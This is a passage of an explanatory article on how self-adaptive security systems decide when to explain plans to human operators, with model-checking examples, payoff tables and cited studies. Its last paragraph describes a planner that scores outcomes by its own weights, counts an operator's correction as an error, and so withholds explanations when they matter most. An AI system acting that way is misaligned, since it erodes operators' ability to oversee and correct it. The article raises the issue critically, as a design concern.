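A system that gives the same explanation with every plan will therefore sometimes waste the operator's time and sometimes tell them too little.

### What a probabilistic model checker does

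The formula is enough for a single decision. But during an attack, one decision affects the next, so the Carnegie Mellon group works out the consequences with a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a model of a system, including the probabilities of its moves, and a precisely stated question about it. The program computes an answer that covers every run the model allows, rather than simulating a sample of runs.

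Garlan's 2021 talk gives two such questions. The first is whether two players acting together can succeed with a probability above 0.8. The second is what the highest expected reward is that one player can secure on the way to success. The program returns a number and, where the model leaves choices open, a strategy that achieves it.

To decide when the system should explain a plan, engineers add a choice to the model between explaining and proceeding without an explanation. For each option, the model includes the operator's possible responses and their probabilities, and every outcome has a score. The model checker finds the strategy with the best expected total score. If that strategy includes an explanation in the current state, the system gives one.

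This can change the answer in the worked example. Suppose the operator will soon have to judge two similar plans, and one explanation prepares them for both. The system loses 5 points to the delay once and gains 6 − 1.8 = 4.2 points on each plan, so explaining is worth 3.4 points overall, although it would lose 0.8 on the first plan alone. However, the model must also include the operator's level of knowledge. With three levels, a model with 10,000 network states grows to 30,000 states.

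Li and colleagues used a model checker called PRISM for the case of an operator on the loop. In their work on a news website, described next, they used PRISM-games, an extension for models in which several players choose their own moves.

### A news website under attack

*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) describes a possible denial-of-service attack on a news website that adjusts itself. Besides approving or rejecting plans, the operator contributes knowledge the system lacks and makes physical changes that software can't. An explanation is valuable here if it helps the operator do their part of the response well.

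According to Garlan's April 2020 project report, explaining is a tactic that the planner can include in the response strategy or leave out, depending on the operator's capability and the resources needed to generate the explanation.

A hypothetical example shows how capability affects the choice. The site can defend itself with captchas, worth 24 points, or ask the operator to connect a spare server, worth 40 points if it works. Explaining what the server is for and where the load is coming from improves the operator's chance of success, but the delay subtracts 4 points.

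| Operator | Chance of success without and with an explanation | Captchas | Operator alone | Operator with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20%, 50% | **24** | 8 | 16 |
| Trained | 50%, 80% | 24 | 20 | **28** |
| Expert | 75%, 80% | 24 | **30** | 28 |

An explanation is worth the delay only for the trained operator. The novice learns just as much from it, but the automatic defence is still better, and the expert should do the job without one. For the trained operator, the explanation also changes who should act, because without it the automatic captchas would be the better choice. A system that picked its response before considering an explanation would therefore pick the captchas and miss the better option.

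The group had worked on this division of labour before it studied explanations. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) describes an operator by opportunity, willingness and capability. An explanation can improve capability and perhaps willingness, but it can't give an operator in another building the opportunity to connect the server. *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Garlan and colleagues) adds that the decision to involve operators should adapt to their training, attention and ability.

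### An industrial control system

*Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the framework of content, effect and cost to a realistic industrial control system, the kind that runs pumps and valves. Its operator is on the loop, which means they supervise the automated system and can intervene.

Attacks on industrial sites such as power and water treatment plants can cause physical harm. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes attackers who manipulate the values of sensors or actuators (devices that move things, such as valves) at these sites. Machine-learning detectors can raise an alarm, but they don't identify which device the attacker manipulated, so the operator has trouble finding the cause.

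Suppose an attacker makes a level sensor in a water plant report that a full tank is nearly empty, and the system opens the inlet valve. "I opened the valve because the tank is nearly empty" would be a faithful explanation, but it repeats the false reading and could persuade the operator not to intervene. "The level sensor reads 20 centimetres, but the flow meter data indicate a level of 180" might take just as long to read and have the opposite effect, because it gives the operator a discrepancy to check.

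The harm from delay also depends here on how soon the tank will overflow. Suppose reading the explanation and checking another gauge takes six minutes, and closing the valve takes two. If the tank will overflow in twelve minutes, the delay does almost no harm. If it will overflow in seven, the same delay causes a flood. A model with a fixed penalty per minute can't represent this difference, but one whose states include the water level can. With seven minutes left, the system should close the valve first and explain while the water is off.

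### Before, during or after the action

Explaining a plan before acting delays good plans as well as bad ones. If the system acts while the operator reads the explanation, good plans start on time, but a bad plan does some damage before the operator stops it. An explanation given afterwards cannot change that plan and is useful mainly for the next one.

The best choice depends on how much of the action the operator can undo. The table uses the figures from the worked example, with a delay of 5 points. The reversible plan costs 50 points if it is wrong and the operator stops it, and 200 if nobody does. The irreversible plan costs 400 points at once if it is wrong. The entries are average losses, so lower is better:

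| Order of events | Reversible plan | Irreversible plan |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reviews the plan without an explanation, then the system acts | 12 | 24 |
| System explains, then acts after approval | 12.8 | **18.8** |
| System acts and explains at the same time | **11.3** | 40 |
| System acts and explains only afterwards | 14 | 40 |

The last row assumes that the operator watches the action and still catches four wrong plans in ten. Blocking an address is close to the reversible case because the operator can unblock it in seconds, and wiping a server is close to the irreversible one. Many actions, such as isolating a server, are in between. The operator can reconnect the server but can't recover the sales lost in the meantime.

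Waiting can also do permanent damage, for example if an intruder steals a database in the meantime. When both waiting and acting may do permanent damage, a temporary, reversible measure is often the sensible choice. The system could block the intruder's traffic immediately, then explain its proposal to wipe the server and wait for approval. Copying the disk first would make the wipe partly reversible, so a mistake in the explanation would do less harm.

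*Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022) reports that practitioners in industry want people on the loop, supervising the system without approving every step, because constant involvement would make them a bottleneck.

 

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review, suggests that some time-critical systems may need to be able to explain themselves continuously, while occasional explanations are enough for others. Operators have the least time to read explanations during the most urgent attacks, but a security system can still generate and store one for every action and interrupt the operator only when it is worth the delay.

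Blumreiter and colleagues propose a loop in which a system could decide whether an explanation is worth the delay. The system monitors itself, its surroundings and possibly the person receiving the explanations, analyses whether something may need explaining, then builds and delivers the explanation. It also uses a model of the recipient, which in a security system could record what the operator has already read.

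### Notifying the operator in advance

Some of the delay comes from interrupting a person who was thinking about something else. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, studied preparatory notifications, which tell operators about a task before they have to do it and are meant to direct their attention to it and help them understand its context. Their model allows for operators who ignore the notice and for differences in training, and it determines when to send a notice and in what form. Their example is people and robots delivering goods together, so applying the model to security goes beyond that example.

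Suppose a planner estimates a 0.6 probability that it will need an operator's approval in ten minutes. Sending a notice carries a penalty of 1 point because it interrupts other work. An operator who has read the notice needs less time for the full explanation, so the penalty for delay falls from 5 points to 2. Without the notice, the system wouldn't explain at all, because explaining would lose 0.8 points. With a prepared operator, explaining gains 6 − 1.8 − 2 = 2.2 points. The notice is therefore worth 2.2 points when it works, rather than the 3 points by which it reduces the delay penalty.

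If the operator reads 80 per cent of notices, the average benefit is 0.6 × 0.8 × 2.2, or about 1.06 points, which is just enough to offset the loss. At 70 per cent it is about 0.92, which is too little. The system also has to detect whether the operator read the notice. Otherwise it will sometimes give the full explanation to an unprepared operator, and the benefit falls to 0.96 even at 80 per cent. A button to acknowledge the notice would solve this, as long as operators don't press it without reading the notice.

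### The operator in the model

The framework takes the operator's response as an input to all these calculations. A model checker can compute the exact consequences of a rise from 40 to 70 per cent, but it can't establish whether real operators would improve that much. In the worked example, with both drawbacks included, explaining is worthwhile only if the rise is at least 34 percentage points, and nobody could justify an estimate of 34 over 30 by guesswork.

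Experiments on people don't settle whether explanations improve or worsen judgement. In the robot study, explanations made participants less likely to reject good plans. The framework counts bad judgement as a possible drawback of explaining, but for operators like these, an explanation would prevent more bad judgements than it caused. In the study of loan applications, explanations made people less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. An explanation could harm such operators' decisions even if it took no time to read. Neither study involved a security response.

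An abstract on CPS-VO describes a later framework that also includes personality traits, because some people benefit from more explanation, or more frequent explanation, than others. The framework treats both the time to explain and the person's response time as drawbacks, and its example is a purpose-built computer game. Accounting for individual differences is more realistic than assuming a single average operator, but it requires measuring more quantities.

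An organisation could measure how much explanations help its own operators catch wrong plans by giving explanations with a random selection of plans. Distinguishing a catch rate of 40 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 40 wrong plans in each group. If one plan in ten is wrong, that means around 800 plans in total, so exercises with planted mistakes would be quicker, though operators may be more alert in an exercise. Measuring the improvement to within 4 percentage points would take over a thousand wrong plans in each group. A more practical approach is to try a range of plausible values and rely on the calculation only when they all lead to the same choice.

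The chance that a plan is wrong is just as hard to estimate. If ten plans in a hundred are wrong and operators without explanations catch four of them, the organisation's records show an error rate of 4 per cent. At that rate, explaining seems to gain only 2.4 points, too little to justify the delay, so the system stops explaining and the other six mistakes stay hidden. Reviewing a random sample of approved plans after each attack would give a better estimate.

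Misaligned plans are a more serious difficulty. Li and colleagues choose explanations that improve the system's overall utility. If the planner calculates that utility with its own weights, it treats an operator's correction as a mistake. When the hospital operator replaces plan B with plan A, the result is 16 points worse by the planner's weights but 40 points better by the hospital's. The planner would therefore not explain its plan in the case where the operator most needs an explanation. The organisation can avoid this by having people set the rule for when to explain, for instance before every irreversible action, and by letting the operator ask for an explanation at any time.
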